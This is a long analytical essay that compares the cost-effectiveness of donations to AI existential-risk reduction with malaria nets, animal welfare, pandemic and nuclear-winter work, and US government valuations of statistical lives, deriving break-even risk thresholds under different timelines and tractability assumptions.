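Estimates for campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens range from about 10 to 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities. The lower estimate is based on weighting animals by their number of neurons. The higher is based on giving a chicken twice the moral weight of a human, which its author concedes most people find too high. At 10,000 times, the campaigns would beat even the $16 estimate for AI safety. But presentists can set aside almost all of the benefit, because a farmed chicken lives between 40 days and two years, and a campaign that succeeds today mostly helps birds that haven't hatched yet. For near-termists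 who count animals born later, the campaigns are a real rival to AI safety. These near-termists also have to decide how to account for the fact that human extinction would end factory farming.

Work on pandemics does good even if an extinction-level pandemic never happens. Vaccines are estimated to have prevented almost 20 million deaths from COVID, and the technology that would help against an engineered plague also helps against ordinary diseases. The cost per life saved by averting extinction through pandemic work is very uncertain. A deliberately cautious paper implies about $100,000, while Lifland guessed $1,000.

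Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, which is why many longtermists rank it below AI. Near-termists have much less reason to do so, since one estimate is that a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people on average. Most of those who survived the blasts could starve if smoke blocked the sun for years. Denkenberger and colleagues propose preparing foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms and protein grown from natural gas. They cite a cost of $0.20 to $400 per life saved in smaller shocks that cut the world's food production by a tenth.

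Several of the people behind those figures work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which does this research, so the figures deserve some scepticism. But an estimate by the research group CEARCH implies a cost of about $170 per life, which would still be far lower than that of GiveWell's charities. By 2022 the idea had received less than $1 million worth of work, mostly from volunteers, and the plan needs about $100 million. It is therefore a serious rival for someone with $10 million to give, but matters less to someone with $10 billion, who could pay for the whole plan and still have nearly all the money left.

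### What a saved child gains if AI is near

How much good a malaria charity does also depends on AI. One forum commenter reasoned that if everyone dies in five years, a child saved today gains five years instead of forty, so a charity that saves a life for £5,000 would have to do it for £625 to achieve as much per pound as before.

The arithmetic is right, but it treats extinction as certain. If AI arrives in *T* years and kills everyone with probability *p*, and the child would otherwise live another *Y* years, then:

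**expected years gained = p × T + (1 − p) × Y**

If AI goes well, *Y* may be much larger than 70, because medicine may improve enough for the child to live far longer. With arrival in five years and a cost of $4,500 per child saved, the cost of each year of life comes to:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Child otherwise lives 70 more years | Child otherwise lives 150 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $64 | $30 |
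| 5% | $67 | $32 |
| 20% | $79 | $37 |
| 50% | $120 | $58 |
| 100% | $900 | $900 |

At a 5% or even a 20% risk of catastrophe, the early arrival of advanced AI hardly reduces the value of saving a child, and a modest chance of much longer lives more than offsets that reduction. Only someone close to certain of catastrophe should think malaria nets have lost most of their value. Longer lives would also make an AI catastrophe worse, since its victims would lose those extra years too.

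In a 2026 calculation, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania assumes that if AI goes well, a donation to GiveWell keeps only 10% of its value, because AI would soon have ended malaria and saved the same child anyway. This is wrong because GiveWell commits money from its main fund within six months, and the grants mostly prevent deaths over the next couple of years. A child who dies of malaria in 2027 can't benefit from a cure in 2031. Unless the cure comes almost at once, she needs the donation to live long enough to benefit from it.

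One forum commenter concluded that if good AI is probably close, cheap and temporary protection becomes more attractive, such as a year of HIV treatment when a charity can't afford to provide it for life, or a cheaper bed net that wears out after a year.

### Benefits that take decades

AI timelines matter more for programmes whose benefits arrive slowly. In 2022 Tristan Cook, a forum writer, argued that donors to global health and animal welfare should consider these timelines when choosing between "fast" and "slow" projects. Fast projects, such as pain relief, produce their benefits straight away, while slow ones, such as schooling, produce them over many years. Cook assumed that slow projects produce no further benefit once AGI arrives, which means weighting each future year's benefit by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then.

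A simple version of one of Cook's examples compares a fast project that does 5 units of good at once with a slow one that does 1 unit a year for 20 years. If AGI is certain to arrive in three years, the slow project does only 3 units, so the fast one does more good. If AGI instead has a 16% chance of arriving each year, which gives a median of about four years, the slow project does about 6 units on average, slightly more than the fast one. Fast projects are therefore the better choice only if the timeline is very short or they are nearly as good to begin with. Cook described his model as an illustration that was sensitive to its inputs, and recommended only a marginal shift in spending.

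Another forum user, Jackson Wagner, replied that the advice was close to parody. He thought that donors who believe AGI is about to transform the world should try to influence what happens, not rush their money into quick improvements in welfare. That is a good objection for donors who think AI work is tractable, but Cook's advice makes sense for someone who expects AGI soon and doubts that money can make it safer.

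*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a forum post from later in 2022, applied similar reasoning to GiveWell's 4% discount rate. Of that rate, 1.7 points reflected people getting richer, which makes extra income worth less to them, and 0.9 points reflected non-monetary benefits that compound over time. The remaining 1.4 points covered the chance of a major change that makes the forecasts irrelevant, and the post argued that transformative AI is such a change. Ajeya Cotra's median of 2040 implied a 3.8% chance of arrival each year, and a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2059 implied 1.9%. The post suggested overall rates of about 7% and 5%. Deworming pays off mainly through higher earnings in adulthood, so a 7% rate would cut its estimated value by 45%, and a 5% rate by 19%.

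The same method gives much higher numbers now. A median of 2040 implies an annual chance of about 5%, and the Metaculus median of November 2030 implies about 16%.

A commenter raised two objections. First, even if AI arrives and nobody dies, it may take years to change life in the poorest countries, so the chance of arrival overstates how quickly the benefits of today's projects disappear. Second, for charities that save lives, only the chance of catastrophe should reduce their estimated value, because a good outcome may make each saved life longer and better. The post's author accepted that a lag would weaken the conclusion but expected it to be short. The second objection seems decisive for malaria nets. The post's argument still applies to deworming, because AI could make the extra earnings worth little whether it goes well or badly.

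GiveWell still seems to use a discount rate close to 4%. That was the rate under discussion when *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reported three outside assessments of Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*. But GiveWell's four current top charities all save children's lives and none does deworming, so the rate affects the comparison with AI less than the 2022 post suggests.

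One group of donors takes a cruder approach and cuts the value of everything except AI work by 40%, a number it chose after informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies. That cut looks far too large for a charity that saves lives in the next two years, unless the risk of death from AI is around 40%.

### Spending now or later

A presentist who is sure that AI is far away doesn't have to choose between AI safety and health, and should fund health now and AI safety later. Suppose AI will certainly arrive in 2066. Invested at 5% a year, $1 billion grows to $4.3 billion by 2056. That leaves ten years to spend it on safety, and by then researchers should know much more about the systems they have to make safe. Presentists can't postpone health spending in the same way, because malaria nets bought in 2056 would mostly protect children who aren't born yet.

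But few people can be that sure. Even for the forecaster with long timelines, just over half of the life-years at stake come from arrival by 2046. If she saves her AI money until then, she gives up any chance of protecting those life-years.

Logarithmic returns alone would favour waiting, because only the total spent before arrival counts and invested money grows. That leaves out several reasons to start early, which Toby Ord discussed in a 2014 paper on the timing of work to reduce existential risk. Work that sets a field's direction, trains people or attracts newcomers is worth more when it comes early. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so ten people working for one year can't replace one person working for ten. Waiting still has an advantage, because people see more clearly what a danger requires as it gets closer. Ord concluded that work in the next decade should focus more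 on direction, skills and growth, with more of the research on particular risks coming later.

That decade is now over. A donor whose median estimate for AI's arrival is 2030 or 2040 has much less reason to save for later, and it may already be too late for the slowest kinds of research. A programme that needs fifteen years of successive steps could help if AI arrives in 2045 but would be unfinished if AI arrives in 2030.

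Short timelines may also give people who donate only to health a reason to donate sooner. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who had pledged to donate part of their income, reasoned that by 2040 a terrible outcome would leave them unable to help anyone, while a wonderful one would leave nobody in much need of help, and that both possibilities favoured giving to global health soon. One reply described a future in between, in which AI takes most jobs, returns on investments rise and billions of people without savings need help, so a donor who had saved could do more. Wagner thought it unwise to save for such a specific future. He expected that donors would have more money and clearer priorities once AI starts to change the economy, but that everyone else would too, so it might be harder to find something useful that nobody was already funding.

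## Finding the thresholds against the best charities

A donor who counts only people alive today should put AI safety ahead of malaria nets if the risk from AI is above some threshold. That threshold depends on how many of today's people will still be alive when the AI arrives, how much of the risk the money removes and what it costs to save a life some other way. The first published comparisons each worked out a cost per life or per year of life from one set of inputs, without solving for the threshold. Two of the best known differ by a factor of 350. The checks on these comparisons below and all the tables of thresholds are new calculations.

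### Lewis's cost per year of life

Lewis first estimated how many years of life would be lost if everyone died tomorrow. He assumed a world population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so each person would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from any cause this century, spread evenly at 0.01% a year. He then assumed that spending $1 billion in a year would remove 1% of that year's risk.

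Multiplying 247 billion by 0.01% and then by 1% gives 247,000 life-years. Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers in his model, such as 0.5% to 2% for the share of the risk removed, which raised the average to about 330,000.

Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000 per life-year. The published average is higher, at $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000, because the model calculates a cost for each of many draws from the input ranges and then averages those costs. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 or 560,000 life-years. The cost per life-year would be $10,000 or about $1,800, for an average of about $5,900. But a donor who made many such bets would save 330,000 life-years per $1 billion on average, at about $3,000 each.

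*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a forum post about how much funders should pay to reduce existential risk, contains an extreme case of the same problem. In its model of AI safety research, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points costs $94 billion on average. Calculating the cost from the average risk reduction per million dollars instead gives $7.4 million. The $94 billion average is so high because the research achieves almost nothing in a few of the model's draws. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should use the $7.4 million figure, and the $3,000 figure from Lewis's model.

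Lewis's 32.5 years is also too low. The survival curve gives 48 years, which lowers the cost to about $2,100 per life-year. That is still more than 30 times the $64 per life-year for nets, assuming each child saved lives another 70 years. These inputs therefore support Lewis's conclusion that reducing extinction risk was a good buy compared with health spending in rich countries, but a worse one than the best global health charities.

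One reader got $40 per life-year from the same inputs by treating the $1 billion as a single payment that removes 1% of the whole century's risk. Lewis's model assumes the $1 billion has to be spent again every year. Lewis agreed that a single payment with that effect would make the result 100 times better for people who count future years in full. Later estimates mostly assume something closer to the single payment.

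### Estimates hundreds of times cheaper

A commenter on Lewis's post described an earlier model, built at the Centre for Effective Altruism, in which 9.8 billion people would each lose 25 healthy years, almost the same total loss as in Lewis's model. It assumed a 7% existential risk by 2050, which 10,000 researchers working for ten years would cut to 6%. At £50,000 per researcher per year, that is £5 billion for about 2.5 billion healthy years, or £2 per healthy year. The commenter thought in retrospect that the true cost should be at least 10 or 100 times higher. Even £200 is a small fraction of Lewis's figure, and the two models differ in nearly every other assumption.

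Lifland based his 2022 estimate for AI on 80,000 Hours' guess that $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk. He assumed the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion, and used Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk. Removing 1% of a 10% risk to 8 billion people saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $375 each. His other estimates were $450 for animal welfare (per human-life equivalent), $1,000 for pandemics, $1,250 for nuclear war and $4,500 for GiveWell's charities.

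By Lifland's figures, AI work is 12 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. He still called them approximately as cost-effective, meaning within a factor of 10 or 100, because the inputs were so uncertain. This seems fair, since small choices can reorder his list. For pandemics, he started from a paper's cautious estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk, then used a cost per life about 100 times lower than the paper implied. For nuclear war, he started from the same $250 billion but divided it by only 10. If he had divided by 100 there too, nuclear work would have cost $125 per life and ranked first.

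With Lewis's central inputs, saving a life costs about $130,000, which is 350 times Lifland's $375. Two differences in their inputs account for almost all of the gap. Lewis would pay $100 billion over a century to remove 1% of the risk, 33 times Lifland's $3 billion. Lewis also puts the risk itself at 1%, while Lifland puts it at 10%. Neither difference concerns population ethics, the subject of most of the argument about longtermism.

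A simpler approach is to calculate how much the spending would have to reduce the risk of extinction. In the forum exchange about Open Philanthropy's spending, one participant considered using $500 million either to fund GiveWell's charities or to double what the funder had spent on AI safety. At $5,000 per life, the charities would save 100,000 people, or 1 in 80,000 of the world's population. The AI safety spending would therefore save more lives in expectation if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.00125 percentage points. The other participant's guesses implied a cut of 0.004 points, about three times the break-even. The first replied that a threefold advantage in such a speculative calculation might not be enough to favor AI safety over GiveWell's charities, given how much more careful GiveWell's estimates are.

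Using today's numbers hardly changes this. With 8.3 billion people and $4,500 per life saved, the break-even reduction in risk is 0.0013 percentage points, or 0.0019 if AI arrives in 30 years. Few people have an intuition for whether $500 million could reduce the risk that much, so it may help to express the reduction as a fraction of the total risk. To break even, the money has to remove one part in 8,000 of a 10% risk, or one part in 800 of a 1% risk.

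### Solving for the risk

AI work costs the money spent divided by the deaths it averts. Setting that equal to the comparator's cost per life and solving for the risk gives:

**threshold risk = money spent ÷ (people still alive at arrival × share of the risk removed × comparator's cost per life)**

On Lifland's inputs, the threshold is $3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 1% × $4,500), or 0.83%. AI work saves more lives than GiveWell's charities if the risk is above that, and his figure of 10% is 12 times the threshold. If the same money removes only 0.1% of the risk, the threshold is 8.3%, and if it removes 0.01%, the threshold is 83%. If half of the people alive today have died by the time AI arrives, each threshold doubles, and the last becomes 167%. A risk can't exceed 100%, so in that case the charities save more lives however dangerous AI is.

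The charity benchmark has improved since 2022. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes its largest grant ever, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. Using that cost and today's population raises Lifland's threshold from 0.83% to 0.88%.

The $4,100 per life already allows for what other donors would have done. The grant buys 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as extra, because the Global Fund, the usual main funder, would otherwise have paid for some of them. Most estimates for AI safety don't include this kind of deduction. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, and in its sensitivity analysis the middle half of the possibilities falls between 5.4 and 20.8 times. If the cost per life varies inversely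 with that multiple, it ranges from roughly $3,200 to $12,200, and the threshold lies between 0.3% and 1.1%.

For a very large donor, the comparison is with less effective grants, because the best ones may get funded anyway. At the time, GiveWell would fund anything at least 6 times as good as its benchmark. A bednet programme that only just qualified would cost around $11,000 per life saved. But GiveWell isn't about to run out of things to fund. It expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025, and aims to put at least $2.5 billion of new money into malaria from 2027 to 2032.

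The estimate of tractability is much harder to update. In the logarithmic model, if each doubling of spending removes 3% of the risk, adding $3 billion to an existing $30 billion removes about 0.4%. This is worse than Lifland assumed, but less than ten times worse.

A scenario by PierreChuzeville suggests that the AI safety field could soon find it harder to use more money. In it, the money available for AI safety in a strict sense rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $6.84 billion a year in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of that well at first. About $20 billion piles up by 2032, and the field can't absorb a full year's money until 2033. If something like this happens and AI arrives in 2031, a donation made in 2026 could still achieve a lot, but one made in 2029 may achieve very little because the field would already have more money than it could use. The scenario isn't a forecast,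 since it depends on share sales that may not happen, but it gives donors with short timelines a good reason not to wait.

### The thresholds by arrival date

The main table assumes that AI arrives on a known date and gives the conditional risk of death above which AI work does more good than malaria nets. Tractability is high if $3 billion removes 1% of the risk, medium if it removes 0.1% and low if it removes 0.01%. The nets cost $4,500 per child saved, and each child saved would live another 70 years if there were no AI catastrophe. The table applies no discounting. An entry of "never" means that nets do more good even if catastrophe is certain.

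| Years until arrival | High: lives | High: life-years | Medium: lives | Medium: life-years | Low: lives | Low: life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 8% | 12% | 83% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 9% | 13% | 87% | 65% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 10% | 16% | 97% | 80% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 11% | 23% | never | never |
| 50 | 1.7% | 5.7% | 17% | 50% | never | never |
| 75 | 4.8% | 33% | 48% | never | never | never |

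The life-year columns allow for the fact that a catastrophe would also kill the children saved by the nets. If AI arrives in *T* years, with *T* no more than 70, and *L* is the number of life-years at stake then:

**threshold risk = 70 ÷ (L × share removed × $4,500 ÷ $3 billion + 70 − T)**

With arrival in 20 years and medium tractability, *L* is 250 billion and the first term in the brackets is 375. Adding 50 gives 425, and 70 divided by 425 is about 16%. Adding the 50 barely changes a threshold of 1%, but it matters a lot in the last column, where a catastrophe is so likely that most of the children saved would die in it. The low-tractability thresholds are higher in lives than in life-years because a child saved by a net counts as a full life even if the child dies five years later.

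Both sides of the comparison have to treat future years the same way. *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets*, a forum post, finds that a published cost of $100 per healthy year for nets includes a 3% annual discount, which shrinks about 80 years to about 30. Without the discount, the cost was about $40. Comparing the $100 with undiscounted years from AI work would make AI work look about two and a half times better than it should.

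If tractability is high, work on AI risk beats the best charities on almost any serious estimate of the risk. The median AI researcher's 5% was for extinction or disempowerment together, but even half of that is enough if AI arrives within about 25 years, whichever unit one uses. Of the estimates of the risk of death discussed earlier, only the superforecasters' 0.5% is too low no matter when AI arrives.

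With medium tractability, the choice between AI risk and the best charities is close. If AI arrives in 20 years, the threshold is a 10% chance of catastrophe when counting lives and 16% when counting life-years. A donor who accepts the risk of death implied by Christiano's figures, between 15% and 25%, should probably fund work on AI risk, while one who thinks the risk is about 5% should buy nets. With low tractability, AI risk comes first only for a donor who thinks a catastrophe is very likely within about 20 years.

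Tractability matters most, since the thresholds at the two ends of its range differ about a hundredfold. Estimates of the conditional risk differ fortyfold. Moving arrival from 10 years away to 50 only doubles the threshold in lives and quadruples it in life-years.

That understates the effect of the date, because a later arrival gives other donors longer to spend. Suppose, as before, that the field has spent $2 billion and will spend another $1 billion a year, with each doubling removing 3% of the risk. An extra $3 billion then removes 1.8% of the risk if AI arrives in 2030 but only 0.35% if it arrives in 2060. The threshold in lives rises about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.4%. A factor of 1.4 comes from people alive today dying before AI arrives, and a factor of five comes from other donors' spending. The threshold in life-years rises from 0.7% to about 8%.

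### When AI stops coming first

One can also fix the risk and solve for the date. This table gives the latest arrival at which AI work still beats nets, assuming again that tractability doesn't depend on the date:

| Conditional risk of death | High: lives | High: life-years | Medium: lives | Medium: life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2049 | never | never | never |
| 5% | about 2100 | about 2073 | never | never |
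| 10% | after 2100 | about 2086 | about 2049 | never |
| 20% | after 2100 | about 2095 | about 2082 | about 2052 |

Here "never" means that nets beat AI work even if AI arrives today. With a 5% risk, AI work beats nets for arrival dates up to the 2070s or later if tractability is high, and never does if tractability is medium. A donor who accepts the 5% and moves their expected arrival date from 2030 to 2060 has no reason to change what they fund.

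Whether reducing AI risk beats the best charities depends on the date in only a few cases, such as a risk of about 1% with high tractability or a risk of 10% to 20% with medium tractability. In those cases the answer often changes around 2050, which is within the range of dates that forecasters still dispute.

Real forecasts spread the probability over many dates. For the three forecasters, with medians of about 2030, 2040 and 2070, the conditional risk has to exceed these levels:

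| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tractability, lives | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| High tractability, life-years | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Medium tractability, lives | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Medium tractability, life-years | 13% | 16% | 32% |
| Low tractability, lives | 90% | never | never |
| Low tractability, life-years | 65% | 80% | never |

If all three forecasters think the risk is 5%, they should all fund work on AI risk if tractability is high and buy bed nets if it is medium. Their choices diverge at higher levels of risk. At 20%, with medium tractability, the forecasters with short and middle timelines should fund AI work whether they count lives or life-years. The forecaster with long timelines should fund it only if she counts lives.

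Timelines matter much more if money protects people only in the year it is spent, as in Lewis's model. If $1 billion removes 1% of a single year's risk, nets save more lives unless that year's risk is above about 0.3%, and more life-years unless it is above about 0.4%. Lewis's risk figure of 0.01% was far below both thresholds. But the forecaster with short timelines gives a 50% chance of arrival between 2027 and 2030. If the conditional risk is 5%, the chance of catastrophe averages about 0.6% a year over that period, so AI work beats nets on both measures, even with Lewis's own figure for tractability.

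For the middle forecaster, the yearly risk is 0.25%, roughly enough for the work to match bed nets in lives saved. For the long forecaster, it is about 0.04%, which is far too low to match them. So a donor who funds work that quickly goes out of date, such as safety tests for a particular model, needs a much better reason to expect AI soon than one who funds lasting knowledge.

### Against cheaper rivals

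With other comparators, the row for arrival in 20 years looks like this, counting lives:

| Comparator | Cost per life | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net programme at GiveWell's funding bar | $11,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 40% |
| Malaria nets | $4,500 | 1.0% | 10% | 97% |
| Chicken welfare, lower estimate | $450 | 10% | 97% | never |
| Food for a nuclear winter | $170 | 26% | never | never |

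AI work beats the lower estimate for chicken welfare only if tractability is high and the risk is above 10%. The risk must be above 19% if the comparison is in life-years, with each equivalent of a human life counted as 70 years. The lower estimate is based on neuron counts, and one commenter on Lifland's post called it about the most pessimistic plausible choice. If chickens are given moral weights closer to a human's, AI work can't beat chicken welfare unless the donor is a strict presentist and excludes chickens that haven't hatched yet.

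The row for food matters mainly to donors who can't fund the whole plan themselves. Someone giving $10,000 should compare AI with whatever good cause is still short of money.

### When the lead is smaller than the error

A donor who doesn't know how tractable the problem is could give equal chances to the high, medium and low levels. On average, $3 billion would then remove 0.37% of the risk. If AI arrives in 20 years, the threshold measured in lives is 2.6%. This is much nearer to the 1% for high tractability than to the 10% for medium, because the high level supplies 90% of the expected benefit. A donor who puts the risk at 5% should therefore fund work on AI risk, even though they think nets are probably the better choice, as they would be if tractability were medium or low.

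That is how expected value works, and it seems right in principle. Someone who can either save one person for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving 100 should usually try to save the 100. But it means the case depends on the most optimistic guess about tractability. If the high level is a mistake, the average falls to 0.055% and the threshold rises to about 18%.

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky objected in 2011 to taking estimates like this at face value. In a passage quoted in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, he prefers strong evidence that a donation does a lot of good to weak evidence that it does far more. He started out sceptical of any charity's claims, and found that estimates tended to look worse when he studied them more closely. He thought donors should adjust a rough estimate towards what they would have expected before seeing it, with larger adjustments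 for rougher estimates.

Suppose a donor expects AI work to do as much good per dollar as bed nets, give or take a factor of ten. They then see an estimate that it does 12 times as much, which could also be wrong by a factor of ten. The initial expectation and the estimate deserve equal weight, so the donor's new figure is the geometric mean of 1 and 12, or about 3.5 times as much good per dollar as nets. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, it deserves only a fifth of the weight, and the figure falls to about 1.6.

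So the adjustment shrinks the lead without removing it. In the first case, the lead would reverse only if the donor started out expecting AI work to do less than a twelfth as much good as nets. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, reaches a similar conclusion. A sceptic could still defend a low starting estimate by arguing that most research projects change nothing. That is plausible for a typical project but less convincing for one that a well-informed donor has chosen from many.

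More research may not narrow the error much. In a September 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, the grant-maker Claire Zabel pointed out that the value of AI projects changes quickly. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. One of the studies GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. An eight-year study of an AI safety programme might not finish before advanced AI arrives.

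Some people respond by spreading their money across causes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, launched a fund in May 2026 that divides donations among eight other funds, covering global health, animals and catastrophic risks, including AI. Rethink Priorities strongly doubts that any one cause is clearly best, because its models are imperfect and returns fall as each cause gets more money. If a donor puts the chance of a near-term AI catastrophe at 10%, the model lowers the value it assigns to everything except AI work by 10%.

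Falling returns are a good reason for a large funder to divide its money, but a weak one for someone with $5,000, who can't change the returns to any of these causes. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify splitting a small donation either, if the donor only wants to save as many people as possible in expectation. It does matter to donors who especially dislike achieving nothing or doing harm. In one cost-effectiveness model, a project with a 45% chance of backfiring if it has any effect is worse than doing nothing for a donor who is even slightly averse to making no difference. Many AI safety projects might be worse than doing nothing for such a donor, but malaria nets wouldn't be.

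### Suspicious convergence

Lifland had another reason to distrust a narrow lead for AI, which he called "suspicious convergence". People who conclude that they should work on AI because they care about trillions of future lives are then told that they should do so even if those lives count for nothing. The best way to achieve one aim is rarely the best way to achieve a very different one, so people who claim that it is may be defending a choice they have already made. Lewis had the same worry in 2018, when he wrote that "we should be suspicious" if reducing extinction risk turned out to be the most cost-effective option on a view that ignores potential people.

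The person who proposed paying $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01-point cut in risk found the convergence less surprising. GiveWell looks for charities with a lot of evidence behind them, so it has to pass over projects that might save more lives but can't be tested. People who fund work on existential risk dropped that requirement and may have found some of those projects. This is a reasonable explanation for why AI work might beat bed nets, but it doesn't explain why AI work would beat other untested projects, such as the plan to feed people after a nuclear war, which are the alternatives that matter to a funder who doesn't require much evidence.

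Longtermists and near-termists who both put AI risk first might still choose quite different projects. Longtermists have good reason to fund refuges in which a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. But for someone who counts only people alive today, a refuge that saves 5,000 of them is worth about as much as $22.5 million of malaria nets. Near-termists should also care less than longtermists about a future in which AI takes control but leaves people alone.

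Scott Alexander, who had argued that the short-term danger is enough to justify work on AI risk without any appeal to the far future, replied to Lifland in the comments. He doubted that the numbers helped with any choice people really face. Most people, he argued, wouldn't count healthy years to decide between preventing their own death and giving chickens bigger cages. The effective altruism movement wasn't following near-termist calculations either, since it spent more on global health than on animals and AI combined. And a perfectly consistent philosopher would have to consider many other awkward questions, such as whether human extinction would be partly good because it would end factory farming. Alexander saw no reason to single out the question of future people.

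He also asked whether ranking AI first meant that the movement should give it all of its money until the best projects had run out, and how anyone could know that they hadn't run out already. Alexander said his own view rested on the simple idea that human extinction would be even worse than many billions of deaths.

Lifland answered that he was thinking about what to tell people who might change careers because of the argument. If the real reason for putting AI first is partly that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, it is misleading to tell them that the deaths alone are reason enough. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, similarly didn't think the estimated lead of 4 to 20 times, not counting future people, made an overwhelming case.

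Alexander is right that most people don't need a cost-effectiveness estimate to want to avoid being killed, and that is enough to interest them in the subject. But he also asks whether the best projects have run out, which is the question of tractability, and a near-termist has to answer it before ranking AI first. His remark about extinction is also inconsistent with the claim that future people are irrelevant, unless he thinks extinction is especially bad for people already alive.

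A donor who distrusts their own reasoning can decide in advance what would change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, expects AI in 20 years and counts lives should switch to malaria nets if they learn that $3 billion removes less than about 0.1% of the risk. If they can't imagine any evidence that would convince them of this, they probably aren't relying on the arithmetic.

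## Finding the thresholds against what governments pay to save lives

Malaria nets save a child for about $4,500. The US government will spend more than $10 million to prevent one expected death among its own citizens, so work on AI risk can be worth funding by the government's standard at a much lower risk of catastrophe than by the charity standard. The threshold formula is the same as for charities, but uses 330 million Americans and $10 million per life. The table gives the threshold if AI arrived today.

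| If $3 billion removes | Threshold against malaria nets, counting everyone | Threshold for the US government, counting only Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the risk | 0.8% | 0.009% |
| 0.1% of the risk | 8% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% of the risk | 80% | 0.9% |

The US government's threshold is about 90 times lower than the malaria-net donor's. It counts only Americans, who are 4% of the world's population, but the government pays more than 2,000 times as much to save a life as the donor does. Even if half of today's Americans have died by the time AI arrives, the highest of the government's thresholds is below 2%. Meeting the threshold shows only that spending on AI risk is worth its cost, not that AI risk should come first.

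### Where the $10 million comes from

The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. In an example from EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate these amounts from surveys, purchases of products such as smoke alarms, and the extra wages people get for dangerous jobs.

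The figure of $10 million per life is much less reliable for large risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rules typically change a person's annual risk by at most 1 in 1,000. At $10 million per life, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million to each American, which most couldn't pay. But a programme that lowers a 5% risk to 4.9% changes each person's risk by 1 in 1,000, so the figure is reasonable for judging it.

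The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Shulman used $4 million in his 2021 interview, which is low by this standard.

US agencies give every life the same value, whatever the person's age. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission tried valuing a child's life at $26 million, twice the figure for an adult. It returned to a single figure in February 2026, citing thin evidence and the oddity of a person's value halving on their 18th birthday (Federal Register, 2026). Agencies have also avoided assigning a lower value to older people's lives since an attempt to do so in 2003 caused a public outcry. A government that follows this practice counts lives rather than life-years, so its case for reducing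 AI risk weakens more slowly as the expected arrival of advanced AI moves later.

Governments don't always apply the test. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing soot and ozone, because it wasn't confident enough in the modelling. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) argue in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that decades of evidence support the estimates. An agency that finds these benefits too uncertain to count would be unlikely to accept guesses about AI risk.

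### Jones's model of how much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it infected or threatened, depending on how one counts. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

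This calculation leaves out whether the money would reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, adds that with a model of one typical American, who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x* for *T* years. At the end of that period there is a single risk of extinction, δ, and anyone who survives it enjoys the rest of their life. The best choice of *x* maximises:

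**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y**

Here *u(c)* is the well-being from consumption, *V* is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value by 1% a year. Each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, which stops the person from spending everything on safety. The risk depends on spending as follows:

**δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)**

The parameter δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can ever remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, which lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%.

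The American in the model is 40 and has 40 years left, worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. If the danger comes in ten years, 30 years will be left by then, so Jones reduces the value to $7.5 million. Future generations count for nothing. The optimal spending is:

| Risk with no spending | Years until the danger | Share of GDP to spend each year | Total, in years of GDP |
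|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 15.8% | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 8.3% | 0.8 |
| 2% | 10 | 23.2% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 5 | 16.9% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 20 | 10.2% | 2.0 |

If the danger is twenty years away instead of five, the yearly share is lower but the total more than doubles, because there are more years to spend in.

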